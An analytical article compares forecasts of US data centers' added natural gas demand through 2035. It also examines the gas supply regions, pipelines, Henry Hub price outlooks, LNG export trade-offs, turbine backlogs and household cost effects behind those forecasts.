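Earlier analyses commonly expected data centers to add 3 to 6 Bcf/d of gas demand by 2030. JPT's *How AI’s Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas*, a spring 2026 article in a petroleum engineering magazine, gives that range without naming the analyses. The range may come partly from an S&P Global model that DatacenterDynamics reported. In that model, data centers needed up to 3 Bcf/d if gas plants provided half of the new capacity, and up to 6 Bcf/d if they provided more. Since 6 Bcf/d is twice the amount for a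 half share, it is roughly what data centers would burn if gas supplied all of their new power.

Data centers could add at most 4.1 Bcf/d of gas demand by 2030, and only if gas plants supplied every new one, according to Enverus' *EIR forecasts modest impact on U.S. natural gas demand* (2025). The company is more confident that on-site plants will add 2.1 Bcf/d. The Dutch bank ING expected demand to grow by 4.2 Bcf/d by 2030, apparently across the whole power sector, according to Invezz's *US gas demand poised to jump 19% by 2030* (2025). The same article reports that the IEA expects gas to provide 130 of almost 250 TWh of new generation for US data centers. Generating 130 TWh would take about 2.7 Bcf/d at a heat rate of 8,000 Btu/kWh.

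BloombergNEF's own forecast is also much smaller for 2030. News accounts don't give its gas figure for that year, but the method used above for 2035 can estimate it. If data centers use 12% of about 4,700 TWh, they will draw 64 GW on average, 36 GW more than in 2025. Supplying 69% of the increase with gas would take 4.8 Bcf/d. The same method underestimated BloombergNEF's figure for 2035, and correcting for that raises the 2030 estimate to 5.9 Bcf/d. Both estimates are within the range of 3 to 6 Bcf/d, so that range doesn't contradict the projection of 15 Bcf/d for 2035.

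### Forecasts for 2035 and beyond

The consulting firm PwC's *Adapting domestic gas infrastructure to meet AI's energy demand* puts data center gas use in 2035 at 7.58 Bcf/d in the low case, 8.55 in the base case and 11.47 in the high case. The text calls these amounts "incremental", but they are almost certainly totals, because the chart's title describes them as total demand and the report compares them with current use of about 1.6 Bcf/d. The web version, *Adapting natural gas infrastructure to meet AI's energy demand*, by Hawk, Abramson and Seale, also describes the 2030 base case of 5.8 Bcf/d as 3.6 times the current level, which is the ratio of 5.8 to 1.6. Subtracting current use leaves growth of 6.0, 7.0 and 9.9 Bcf/d by 2035.

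The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's forecast is the closest to BloombergNEF's. Wood Mackenzie's *Defying gravity* (2026) forecasts that the US power sector will burn 17 Bcf/d more gas by the mid-2030s than in 2025, an increase of nearly 50%. A company statement in Rigzone's *Decade of Cheap Henry Hub Gas Coming to End, WoodMac Warns* attributes all of that increase to data centers and AI, while the report itself describes them as the driver of growth in the sector as a whole. It is therefore safer to compare the 17 Bcf/d with BloombergNEF's forecast for the whole power sector, which ServerNews gave as 18 Bcf/d of growth, also about 50%.

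The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects slower growth in gas use. In most cases in its 2026 outlook, the power sector burns between 2.9 and 15.2 Bcf/d more gas in 2050 than the 35.2 Bcf/d it burned in 2025, according to Certrec's *Domestic and International Demand Drive Natural Gas Production Growth*, a copy of an EIA article. BloombergNEF expects data centers alone to add about as much as the top of that range by 2035.

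The pipeline company Kinder Morgan gave a high estimate in April 2024, two years before BloombergNEF. It said AI data centers could add 7 to 10 Bcf/d of gas demand "in coming years" if gas supplied 40% of their electricity, Young reported in *Natural gas*. If gas supplied 69%, the increase would be 12 to 17 Bcf/d.

The same method can convert CERA's and Rystad's forecasts of electricity demand into gas use. CERA's 600 TWh of growth would add 9.2 Bcf/d, assuming BloombergNEF's gas share and a heat rate of 8,000 Btu/kWh. Rystad expects data center demand to grow by more than 100 GW between 2024 and 2035, according to Godsil. That would add about 8.3 Bcf/d if the 100 GW is capacity running at 62% utilization, or 13.4 Bcf/d if it is average power use.

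| Forecast | Date | Target year | Growth in Bcf/d | On-site gas included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | September 2026 | 2035 | 15 | Accounts conflict |
| Wood Mackenzie, whole power sector | July 2026 | Mid-2030s | 17 | Unclear |
| Kennedy (Energy Flux), three cases | November 2026 | 2035 | 3.7, 8.2, 13.6 | Yes |
| PwC, three cases | 2026 | 2035 | 6.0, 7.0, 9.9 | Yes |
| EIA, whole power sector, most cases | April 2026 | 2050 | 2.9–15.2 | Not stated |
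| Kinder Morgan | April 2024 | "Coming years" | 7–10 | Not stated |
| Analyses cited by JPT | Spring 2026 | 2030 | 3–6 | Not stated |
| ING, apparently whole power sector | November 2025 | 2030 | 4.2 | Not stated |
| Enverus, maximum | December 2025 | 2030 | 4.1 | Yes, 2.1 |
| IEA, converted from TWh | 2025 | 2030 | About 2.7 | Not stated |

### Where the assumptions part

PwC starts with 280 to 340 GW of announced US data centers. In its base case, developers complete 72% of them, or 202 to 245 GW, which is more than the 194 GW in BloombergNEF's forecast. But PwC then deducts more for failed permits and late delivery, and it assumes that efficiency improves every year. It also assumes that other power sources will replace 40% to 48% of the gas by 2035.

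PwC forecasts gas use of 8.55 Bcf/d but doesn't give the resulting electricity use. If gas supplies 56% of data centers' electricity and power plants burn 8,000 Btu of gas per kWh, data centers would use an average of 79 GW from all sources. That is about 690 TWh a year, close to CERA's forecast and a third below the 120 GW that BloombergNEF expects.

| Change to PwC's base case | Total gas use in 2035 |
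|---|---|
| None | 8.55 Bcf/d |
| Gas share raised to 69% | 10.5 Bcf/d |
| Average electricity use raised to 120 GW | 13.1 Bcf/d |
| Both | 16.1 Bcf/d |

With both changes, PwC's total rises close to 17 to 18 Bcf/d, the sum of BloombergNEF's projected growth and present use. The change in electricity use accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, and the change in gas share accounts for the rest.

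Enverus forecasts less gas use than BloombergNEF almost entirely because it expects less data center capacity. Its rule of thumb of 0.14 Bcf/d per gigawatt is close to the 0.15 that BloombergNEF's figures imply for data centers supplied by gas. But Enverus expects only 30 GW of new data centers by 2030, while BloombergNEF expects 71 GW by then and 147 GW by 2035. With 147 GW, Enverus's maximum would be 20 Bcf/d, and a gas share of 69% would reduce it to 13.9.

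The two firms were much closer when Enverus published its forecast. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected about 38 GW of new capacity by 2030. Enverus counts confirmed projects and cites the drop in connection requests in Ohio. Other evidence at the time also supported caution. *Data centers to lift US gas demand, but LNG looms larger* (Staines, 2025) cites an analyst at the data company SynMax, who said that developers planned to open around 25 GW of data centers in 2026 but that satellite images suggested only about 12 GW were on schedule. The analyst expected the rest to open late, not to be canceled. Such delays support a low forecast for 2030 better than one for 2035.

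The EIA's figures are also low mostly because it expects data centers to use less electricity. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) includes a High Electricity Demand case, in which the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050 and computing gets more efficient only as fast as it has in the past. In that case, data center servers use 818 TWh in 2050, 84% more than in the agency's baseline. If cooling and other equipment added 30% (an assumed figure), the total would be about 1,060 TWh, which is about what BloombergNEF expects data centers to use in 2035, 15 years earlier.

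The baseline also assumes that a 2024 emissions rule stays in force and limits new gas plants without carbon capture to 40% utilization. In the outlook's scenario without the rule, power companies burn slightly less gas overall. They build about 365 GW of new gas capacity instead of 430 GW, run the most efficient plants more, and keep more coal plants open.

The EIA describes these cases as possible outcomes under given assumptions, not predictions, and warns readers not to treat the baseline as the most likely one.

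### A model with adjustable limits

In November 2026, the newsletter Energy Flux released a model of how much gas AI data centers might burn. Subscribers can change the model's assumptions, including how long projects take, what share of new gas plants serves data centers and how efficiently each kind of plant runs.

The model begins with 378 GW of gas plants in development across the United States. Global Energy Monitor, the research group that compiled the list, found that developers intend half of that capacity to power data centers directly. Running that half at 60% utilization and a heat rate of 8,000 Btu per kWh would take about 21 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The model lowers that figure to account for abandoned projects, permits and turbine supply. It also separates on-site plants that run all the time from backup and bridge plants.

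Kennedy describes three ready-made cases:

| Case | Main assumptions | Extra gas by 2030 | Extra gas by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash | Permit fights and turbine shortages; demand grows at the IEA's slower pace | 1.4 Bcf/d | 3.7 Bcf/d |
| Balanced build-out | Turbine makers expand as planned; demand follows Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's reference case | 3.8 Bcf/d | 8.2 Bcf/d |
| AI race | The largest cloud companies build as much as they can | 6.4 Bcf/d | 13.6 Bcf/d |

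A successful backlash against data centers would cut gas use in the balanced case by 4.5 Bcf/d in 2035. Kennedy found that this matters more than any choice of turbines or engines, or how owners run them, because restrictions on data centers directly reduce their electricity use. Even the AI race case is 9% below BloombergNEF's forecast of 15 Bcf/d.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that utilities can connect data centers as fast as developers want. BloombergNEF, by contrast, expects slow connections to push developers toward on-site power plants. Kennedy's first analysis suggests that including grid delays would lower the 2030 figures in the two higher cases but barely change the 2035 figures.

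### What the forecasters have to gain

Kinder Morgan earns money by moving gas, so a high forecast helps it make the case for new pipelines. Gas producers have a similar interest, and some are moving into power generation, a business they expect to supply with gas. Chevron, for example, is a partner in a plan for up to 4 GW of gas plants at US data centers, according to JPT.

Consultancies' interests are harder to judge. PwC advises oil and gas companies, utilities and technology firms, and its report recommends gas infrastructure to investors. That gives it a reason to prefer a high forecast, but the growth in its base case is less than half of BloombergNEF's. Enverus gets data from 95% of US energy producers and sells analysis to the energy industry, but told it to expect a "marginal impact" from data centers in the next few years. David Braziel, who runs the gas market consultancy RBN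 Energy, told Staines that the data center industry may be building far too much, and expected data centers to add only about 1.2 Bcf/d of gas demand in Texas and Louisiana over five years. Forecasts that a firm's customers won't like deserve some extra trust, though they can still be wrong.

Environmental groups can also use a high forecast as a warning. Oil & Gas Watch, whose publisher campaigns against pollution from the industry, reported the higher total of 18 Bcf/d. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds efforts to close coal plants and stop new gas plants, commissioned BloombergNEF's November report, according to the firm's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026). There is no sign that the charity paid for the September gas projection, and BloombergNEF's subscribers include companies that lose money if its forecasts are wrong.

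The gas industry and its opponents both have reasons to repeat the highest figure, so its popularity with both sides is weak evidence that it's accurate. The EIA has the least to gain, and by law it doesn't need any other official's approval for its forecasts, but that independence doesn't make its assumptions about AI any better.

### An outlier or only more recent

BloombergNEF has the highest central forecast in the table for data centers alone. Its 15 Bcf/d is about twice the growth in PwC's base case and higher than the top cases from PwC and Energy Flux. Its forecast nine months earlier, in December, was 6.9 Bcf/d, which was in the middle of the other forecasts and close to PwC's base case of 7.0.

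Part of the change is due to timing, because ING, Enverus and the IEA made their forecasts before developers announced another 101 GW of data centers. Other forecasters have also been raising their estimates. The consultancy CRA has raised its forecast of gas demand from power plants by 45% in two years, and Wood Mackenzie has raised its own in successive annual outlooks because of data centers. The EIA also expects more electricity demand than it did in 2025, with gas plants meeting most of the increase, according to Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*.

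But Energy Flux published its model two months after BloombergNEF's projection, and its middle case is only 8.2 Bcf/d. Timing therefore doesn't fully explain why BloombergNEF is at the high end. The main reason is its forecast of how much electricity data centers will use. Wood Mackenzie is also at the high end, with a nearly identical figure for the power sector.

Gas use in 2026 has so far given the high forecasts little support. In July, Enverus said power demand and gas-fired generation were both below expectations (Haubert, 2026, *U.S. natural gas prices face power demand drag*). EIA's *Natural gas for power generation flat this summer* forecast that power plants would burn 43.7 Bcf/d from June to September, the same as a year earlier, with new renewable plants covering most of a 2% rise in electricity demand.

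That forecast is compatible with a gas share of 69%, because gas use might have fallen if data centers hadn't grown. The EIA also modeled faster demand growth through 2027 and found that power companies would meet it mainly by running gas plants more. In that scenario, gas-fired generation would rise 7.3% from 2025 to 2027 instead of 1.7%, a difference of roughly 2 Bcf/d. One slow year is also weak evidence about 2035, since BloombergNEF expects more than half of the new data center capacity to open after 2030.

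## Where the gas would come from and what it would cost

The United States produced about 107 Bcf/d of natural gas in 2025, according to *Natural Gas Market Indicators* from the American Gas Association, the gas utilities' trade group. US customers used about 92 Bcf/d, of which power plants burned 35. Another 15.1 Bcf/d left by ship as LNG, according to the EIA, and pipelines carried roughly 6 Bcf/d to Mexico. Consumption and exports exceed production because the country also imports gas from Canada.

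BloombergNEF expects demand to grow faster than supply. The table converts the figures in ServerNews from metric units.

| Part of the US gas balance | Change from 2025 to 2035 | Level in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas for power plants | +18 Bcf/d | 54 Bcf/d |
| LNG exports | +21 Bcf/d | About 36 Bcf/d |
| All other demand (by subtraction) | +7 Bcf/d | Not reported |
| Supply | +35 Bcf/d | About 142 Bcf/d |
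| Demand that supply would not cover | | 11 Bcf/d |

Three other kinds of demand could account for most of the 7 Bcf/d. LNG terminals use gas equal to about 14% of what they export, which would add 3 Bcf/d. New factories could add 2 Bcf/d, and pipeline exports to Mexico could add more than 1 Bcf/d.

Other sources support parts of this account. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas and LNG Outlook* (2026), a free summary, projects that the gas going into LNG terminals will double by 2035. The research firm East Daley Analytics expects LNG to take about 35 Bcf/d that year, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *35 Bcf/d of LNG Demand by 2035* (2026). The 11 Bcf/d shortfall appears only in ServerNews.

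An older forecast raises a doubt about how much of the power sector's growth comes from data centers. In November 2025, BloombergNEF expected data centers' gas use to rise from 1.8 Bcf/d in 2025 to 6.8 in 2035, according to Stockman's *Pay Baby Pay*, a report for Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels. The 6.9 Bcf/d that news outlets reported from the December forecast is so close to 6.8 that it may also have been total use. ServerNews describes the 15 Bcf/d in the September forecast as an increase, but if it is also a total, data centers would add only about 13 Bcf/d.

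### Why the shortfall can't last

BloombergNEF says the US market could go from surplus to deficit as early as 2028. Companies could cover a deficit by drawing on storage, but only for a while. The consultancy Energy Aspects expected them to have 3.9 trillion cubic feet in storage at the end of October (*Henry Hub is waiting on new LNG terminals*, 2026). A deficit of 11 Bcf/d would use up all of it in less than a year.

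Before a shortfall occurred, buyers would bid up the price, leading producers to drill more and some customers to use less. BloombergNEF expects this too, and writes that US prices and the global LNG market would have to adjust. A forecast shortfall therefore means that, at the expected price, customers would want more gas than producers would supply.

Higher prices might close the gap between supply of 142 Bcf/d and demand of 153 Bcf/d. Suppose a 10% higher price eventually raises supply by 3% and cuts demand by 2% (both figures are invented). A price about 15% higher would then balance the two, with producers supplying 6.4 Bcf/d more and customers using 4.6 Bcf/d less.

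In that example, total demand falls by 3%. If every customer cut back equally, data centers' gas use in 2035 would fall by only about 0.5 Bcf/d. At the other extreme, if producers added no extra supply and power plants made all the cuts, growth in the power sector's gas use would drop from 18 Bcf/d to 7. So the shortfall alone doesn't rule out 15 Bcf/d for data centers. The outcome depends on how cheaply producers can expand and which customers cut back.

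### Three regions with most of the new gas

US producers get most of their gas by fracking, which means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it. Output from a fracked well falls steeply after the first months, so companies must keep drilling just to maintain production.

Stockman uses projections from Rystad Energy, which expects US gas production to rise by 37.5 Bcf/d between 2025 and a peak in 2038. That is close to the growth BloombergNEF expects by 2035. Three regions would provide nearly all of Rystad's projected increase, while output in most others would stay flat or decline.

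| Region | Share of 2025 output | Projected growth | What new production needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachia (Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Ohio) | 33% | 7.3 Bcf/d by 2040 | Mostly $2–3 per thousand cubic feet now, more than $3 later |
| Permian Basin (Texas, New Mexico) | 21% | 10.6 Bcf/d by 2040 | Oil above $60 a barrel |
| Haynesville (Louisiana, Texas) | Nearly 15% | Over 21 Bcf/d by the late 2030s | Mostly above $4 per thousand cubic feet by the early 2030s |

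(A price per thousand cubic feet is about 4% higher than the same price per MMBtu.)

Permian companies drill mainly for oil, and gas comes up with it. They sell this "associated gas" for whatever they can get, because the oil has already paid for the well. The current oil price favors more drilling. The EIA's October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts an average of $84 a barrel in 2027, well above what Rystad's projection requires. But the price is high because of the war in the Persian Gulf, and Stockman reports that many producers don't expect the high price to last.

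The Haynesville has plenty of gas, but it lies deep. In the western part, wells go down at least 17,000 feet into very hot, high-pressure rock. Rystad's analysts estimate that such a well can yield twice as much gas as a typical older Haynesville well at three times the cost, so each unit of gas costs 50% more. The last 2 Bcf/d of the region's projected growth depends on a gas price of at least $5 per thousand cubic feet.

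If the country needs gas from these expensive wells, the market price has to be high enough to cover their costs, and producers with cheaper wells receive the same price, apart from differences in transport costs. Rystad expects gas that costs more than $4 per thousand cubic feet to make up nearly 20% of output by the late 2030s, up from 4% in 2025.

Appalachian gas is among the cheapest to produce, yet the region's output is barely growing. In September the EIA's regional figures showed production rising in the Permian and the Haynesville but flat in Appalachia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Sept. STEO* (2026). Companies in Appalachia have also been using up their stock of drilled but unfracked wells, which fell below 500 in November for the first time since 2022, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88; M-U DUCs Plunge* (2026).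 Growth will therefore require more drilling.

### Pipelines

The main problem with Appalachian gas is transporting it. The gas fields are far from the LNG terminals on the Gulf Coast, and permit disputes and lawsuits have delayed or stopped several pipelines in the eastern states. Nationally, gas demand grew 49% between 2013 and 2024, while pipeline capacity grew 26%, according to Power Magazine's *Record Power Burn Expected This Summer*.

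The Permian, by contrast, has had more gas than its pipelines can carry. Prices at Waha, a trading hub in West Texas, have often been negative in 2026, meaning producers paid others to take their gas so they could keep pumping oil. The data company FactSet expects new pipelines with a capacity of about 4.5 Bcf/d to open in late 2026. Two pipelines that opened in 2025 already let the Haynesville send out another 3.5 Bcf/d.

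Pipeline companies are also expanding to serve data centers. DiChristopher and Staines (2026) reported for S&P Global that Williams plans to add 0.75 Bcf/d to its Transco system because of demand in Virginia. Supplying 15 Bcf/d would take 20 expansions of that size, although some new plants can use existing capacity. TC Energy plans to spend $1.5 billion on 0.8 Bcf/d of capacity for new gas plants in the Appalachian region. If it recovered 10% of the cost each year and the pipeline ran full, transport would add about $0.50 per MMBtu to the price of the gas.

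Developers can avoid some of this expense by building data centers near the gas. DiChristopher and Staines report that many of the data centers planned with their own power plants would be in gas-producing regions such as Appalachia's Marcellus Shale. LNG terminals have to be on the coast, so data centers could use Appalachian gas that exporters would struggle to reach. The two markets would still be partly connected, since gas burned in Ohio is no longer available to customers farther down the pipeline.

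### Low prices now and $5 forecasts

The US benchmark price, at the Henry Hub in Louisiana, averaged $3.53 per MMBtu in 2025. It fell to an average of $2.93 from June to August 2026, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026). In November the EIA expected $2.87 for the winter and $2.88 for 2027.

Wood Mackenzie expects the gas price to approach $5 by 2035, before inflation, according to World Oil's *Wood Mackenzie* (2026). In its July report, the consultancy attributes the increase to growth in LNG exports and gas power, and to companies having already drilled much of the best land. Associated gas, which cost almost nothing extra to produce, provided about half of the growth in US supply over the past decade, but Wood Mackenzie expects it to provide less than 20% over the next one. Rystad is more optimistic about associated gas, since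 it expects the Permian to meet a little over 30% of demand growth.

Wood Mackenzie also sees no large untapped gas regions in the United States. It expects companies to keep finding cheaper ways to drill, but future wells will produce less and often be farther from customers.

| Forecast | Date | Henry Hub price per MMBtu |
|---|---|---|
| EIA | November 2026 | $2.88 in 2027 |
| American Gas Association, midpoint of other forecasts | Early 2026 | About $3.70 in 2030 |
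| East Daley | August 2026 | $5 by 2031 |
| Wood Mackenzie | July 2026 | Nearly $5 by 2035, without inflation |

A year earlier, Wood Mackenzie had forecast $5 by 2030 and $6 by 2035, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal. The cut to its 2035 forecast may be smaller than it looks. If the older figures included inflation of 2% a year, $6 in 2035 would be worth about $4.90 in 2025 money.

In June 2026, Henry Hub futures (contracts to deliver gas at a fixed price on a later date) for the 2030s mostly cost $3 to $4, which suggests that traders were less worried than the forecasters. But these prices are weak evidence of what the market expects because, as Stockman points out, hardly anyone trades contracts so far ahead. Only seven contracts for January 2030 changed hands.

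Recent experience is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of shortage. In January 2026, the EIA expected demand to outgrow supply in 2027 and push the price to almost $4.60. Ten months later, its price forecast for 2027 was 37% lower, partly because of mild weather and partly because production had grown faster than expected. The January forecast implied output of about 111.5 Bcf/d in December 2027, while Energy Aspects now expects about 113 Bcf/d by the end of 2026.

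BloombergNEF's forecast of a deficit from 2028 is consistent with today's low prices, because Energy Aspects expects little new LNG capacity before the second half of 2027, followed by growth of 3.6 Bcf/d in the terminals' gas use in 2028. Producers would need to respond quickly again, and keep doing so for years to reach the 2035 figures. To meet all of BloombergNEF's projected demand, production would have to grow about 43% in ten years. It grew 60% between 2010 and 2019, when producers had much better land left to drill and their investors tolerated low profits, but only 16% between 2020 and 2025.

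### Who uses less when the price rises

Utilities with both coal and gas plants can respond to higher gas prices within days by running their coal plants more. In 2026, cheaper gas led them to burn more gas instead. The consultancy Energy Ventures Analysis expected switching from coal to add 3.1 Bcf/d to gas use that summer, up from 1.2 Bcf/d the summer before. Higher prices could reverse this switch, but plant closures limit how far, because owners have shut more than 80 GW of coal capacity since 2018.

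Over several years, power companies can also build other kinds of plants. A gas price of $5 instead of $3.53 adds about $10 per megawatt-hour to the fuel cost of an efficient gas plant, which makes solar, wind and batteries more competitive. Data centers would still get their electricity, but gas might supply less of it than the 69% that BloombergNEF expects. Owners of on-site gas plants don't have this alternative unless they can also connect to the grid.

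LNG buyers compare the US price with the price overseas. Under a typical long-term contract, the buyer pays 115% of the Henry Hub price for the gas, plus a fixed fee for liquefying it. The buyer owes the fee even without taking the gas, so it doesn't affect the decision to cancel a shipment. A cargo is worth taking as long as the Henry Hub price stays below this limit:

highest workable Henry Hub price = (overseas price − shipping cost) ÷ 1.15

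With an assumed shipping cost of $1.50 per MMBtu, the limit varies enormously:

| Overseas market | Overseas price per MMBtu | Henry Hub price at which buyers cancel |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026, with tankers blocked in the Strait of Hormuz | $28.50 | $23.50 |
| February 2026 | About $11 | $8.30 |
| Possible glut (assumed price) | $7 | $4.80 |

At October's prices, exports would stay profitable after almost any increase in the Henry Hub price, so US power plants and factories would have to cut back first. In a glut, exporters could cut back first, at about the price Wood Mackenzie forecasts for 2035. Exporters cut back in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand and buyers canceled US cargoes from April to August.

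In July, BloombergNEF forecast a world surplus of more than 100 million tons of LNG a year by 2031, according to Semafor. That is about 13 Bcf/d, more than the US shortfall projected for 2035. If the surplus lasted until then, the US could export enough less LNG to close its gap, and other countries would still have enough. But BloombergNEF thinks the surplus could disappear in the 2030s if Asian countries start using much more LNG. Damage to Qatar's main LNG plant in March 2026 may also have delayed the surplus.

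Other estimates of the price at which exports would suffer are within the range in the table. The consulting firm BCG (2025) thought winter prices above $6 could threaten exports. An analyst at FactSet put the limit at about $7, given world prices at the time, according to *US gas market expected to tighten in 2026*. A column in Gas Processing News, *U.S. LNG exporters could lose out as AI gas demand booms* (2025), argued that data centers could drive prices high enough to hurt exporters.

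### The cost to data centers and households

A 1 GW data center that runs all year on its own gas plant, with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu/kWh, burns about 79 million MMBtu. If the price of gas rose from $3.53 to $5 per MMBtu, that gas would cost $116 million more a year, or about 1% of the rent the data center's chips could earn. An increase to $10 would add about 5%. Higher gas prices are therefore unlikely to make data center owners use less power, though owners may care more about the price if computing rents fall.

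Households would feel the same increase much more. A household that uses 60 MMBtu a year for heating, hot water and cooking would pay about $88 more a year. Gas itself made up 31% of the average household gas bill in 2023, and the rest mostly covered delivery and taxes. The bill would rise by about 13% if that share were unchanged, and by more if it had grown.

Electricity would also cost more. Suppose the home uses 10,500 kWh a year and its utility gets 40% of its power from gas. If the utility passes on only the added cost of that gas, the household pays about $43 more a year. But in many regional markets, the most expensive plant running sets the price paid to all of them. If that were always a gas plant, and utilities passed on the full increase, the household would pay about $108 more.

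At the higher price, US customers would pay about $51 billion more a year for the gas they use now. Buyers of the 15 Bcf/d for new data centers would pay only about $8 billion more. So although data centers would help raise the price, other customers would pay most of the increase, which would go to gas producers. Data center companies wouldn't prevent this by paying for their own power plants and grid connections, because they would still buy gas in the same market as everyone else.

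None of this has reached households yet. The EIA expects homes that heat with gas to spend less this winter than last, including 14% less in the Northeast, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Oct. STEO* (2026).

### Exports or data centers

Stockman argues that LNG exports will raise US gas prices more than data centers will. Companies are building or starting up about 20 Bcf/d of new export capacity, all of which should be open by 2031. For data centers, Stockman mainly used BloombergNEF's November 2025 forecast of 5 Bcf/d of growth.

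With the September forecast, the comparison is much closer, at 21 Bcf/d of growth for exports and 15 for data centers. The projected shortage depends on both. BloombergNEF projects that supply will rise by 35 Bcf/d, which would be enough to cover the rise in total demand without new exports (25 Bcf/d) or without new data centers (31 Bcf/d).

LNG exports will likely add more to gas demand than data centers over the next few years, because most of the terminals are already under construction and many data centers in the 2035 forecast don't yet have permits. After that, power plants may add more. Wood Mackenzie now expects them to overtake LNG exports as the largest source of growth in North American gas demand, adding more than 27 Bcf/d between 2026 and 2043, though only about 4 Bcf/d of that in the next five years.

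The gas industry replies that the country has plenty of gas but lacks pipelines. Dena Wiggins, head of the Natural Gas Supply Association, a producers' group, made this case to Power Magazine, and Toby Rice of EQT blamed years of canceled pipeline projects, as McCartney and DiSavino reported. The American Gas Association estimates that companies could recover 3,900 trillion cubic feet of gas with current technology, enough for about 100 years at the present rate of production. That estimate doesn't account for cost, so it doesn't show that the gas would stay cheap.

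The industry's better evidence is that gas averaged $3.53 in 2025, only slightly above the $3.31 average of the 2010s, even though LNG exports had grown by nearly 150% since 2020. Prices did spike after Russia invaded Ukraine and Europe began buying far more American LNG. Negative prices at Waha also show that a lack of pipelines can keep cheap gas from reaching buyers. More pipelines from Appalachia and the Permian would probably hold prices down, but they wouldn't make it cheaper to drill in the Haynesville, where Rystad expects more than half of the growth.

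## What could keep the plants and data centers from being built

Even with enough gas, developers have to build the data centers and the plants that power them. BloombergNEF expects 147 GW of new data centers and a 15 Bcf/d increase in gas use by 2035, so every 10 GW that developers fail to open by then would lower that increase by about 1 Bcf/d.

BloombergNEF's discount for past completion rates already covers some of these failures, because those rates reflect earlier permit refusals, lawsuits and failed financing. An obstacle therefore lowers the forecast only if it proves worse than in the past.

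### Turbines

Three companies lead the market for large gas turbines, and all three have years of orders to fill. The figures in the table come from GE Vernova (2026) and Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026).

| Manufacturer | Waiting orders, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW, rising to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 | Now booking 2031 |
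| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | About three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | Aims to double its 2024 level | Not given |

Data centers are a large part of the reason turbine orders are rising. S&P Global reported that CERA counted 51 GW of orders in 2025 and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026. At that first-quarter pace, orders in 2026 would pass the record of 66 GW set in 2000.

If GE Vernova carries out its plans and Siemens Energy keeps up its present rate, the two will ship about 300 GW of turbines from 2027 to 2033. A large plant takes about two years to install, so turbines shipped after that would mostly miss 2035. The United States has a third of the world's gas power capacity in development, according to *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), a report for Global Energy Monitor. If it received a third of the turbines, it would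 get about 100 GW.

At a heat rate of 8,000 Btu/kWh, 15 Bcf/d of gas fuels plants that produce 81 GW continuously. Producing that much takes 95 GW of capacity at 85% utilization, or 135 GW at 60%. The supply of new gas plants looks tight because other customers need them too.

Existing plants can fill part of the gap. Martos's figures imply that the country has roughly 570 GW of them, which produce about a third of their maximum on average. Raising that by five percentage points would add an average of 28 GW, though not at peak hours. Piston engines, fuel cells and Mitsubishi's turbines also add to the supply. The turbine shortage is therefore a stronger reason to doubt forecasts for 2030 than for 2035.

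GE Vernova may not expand its turbine output as much as it plans. Jaffe reports that Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, expects the company to raise output to 30 GW a year only if it wins firm orders for later years. If output stayed at 20 GW a year, the company would ship about 50 GW less by 2033, including 17 GW less to the US. US gas use would then be about 1.7 Bcf/d lower, assuming the missing turbines would have run at 60% of capacity in combined-cycle plants and nothing replaced them.

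Manufacturers have become more willing to expand, however. In October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification yet for going beyond 20 GW, according to Utility Dive. By July 2026, the company was preparing for 30 GW.

Strazik also called an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt a practical illustration of US prices at the time. That is about three times the pre-boom cost that NextEra's chief executive gave. Prices have probably risen since, because in January 2026 GE Vernova was charging 10 to 20 percentage points more for new reservations than for orders it already held, according to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

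If gas plants cost another $500 per kilowatt to build, electricity from a new plant that runs most of the year would cost about $5 more per megawatt-hour. This would matter little to a data center owner, whose chips could earn the extra $0.5 billion for a 1 GW plant in two or three weeks. It would matter much more to a utility comparing gas with solar and batteries, so expensive turbines are more likely to lower gas's share of the electricity than to stop data centers from being built.

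Developers who can't wait for a turbine are buying engines. Planned engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, according to Martos. But engines are scarce too. In September the AI company Anthropic took over another buyer's order for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators, at a reported price of $3.4 billion, or $2,000 per kilowatt. Kennedy points out that this doesn't increase generator production, because another customer loses its place. Engines also burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than combined-cycle plants, so a shortage of large turbines could raise gas use at the data centers that do open.

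### How many of the proposed plants will open

Global Energy Monitor counted 378 GW of US gas plants in development in mid-2026, up 50% in six months. Half of that, 189 GW, would mainly power data centers, on site or through a dedicated supply. Texas had 122 GW in development, more than any country outside the US. Nationwide, 52 GW was under construction, including 16.9 GW for data centers.

S&P Global counts much less planned capacity than Global Energy Monitor does. It found 156.9 GW of planned fossil fuel plants, about 98% of it gas, and the total grew only 1% in the second quarter. S&P's count may leave out many of the plants that would serve a single data center. Without those plants, Global Energy Monitor's total would be 189 GW, which is reasonably close to S&P's.

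Many of the projects are still little more than plans. More than half of those for data centers have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter have no stated opening year. A shortage of skilled workers is another obstacle. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus said there aren't enough people who can do the electrical work for a data center with its own power system, Latitude Media reported.

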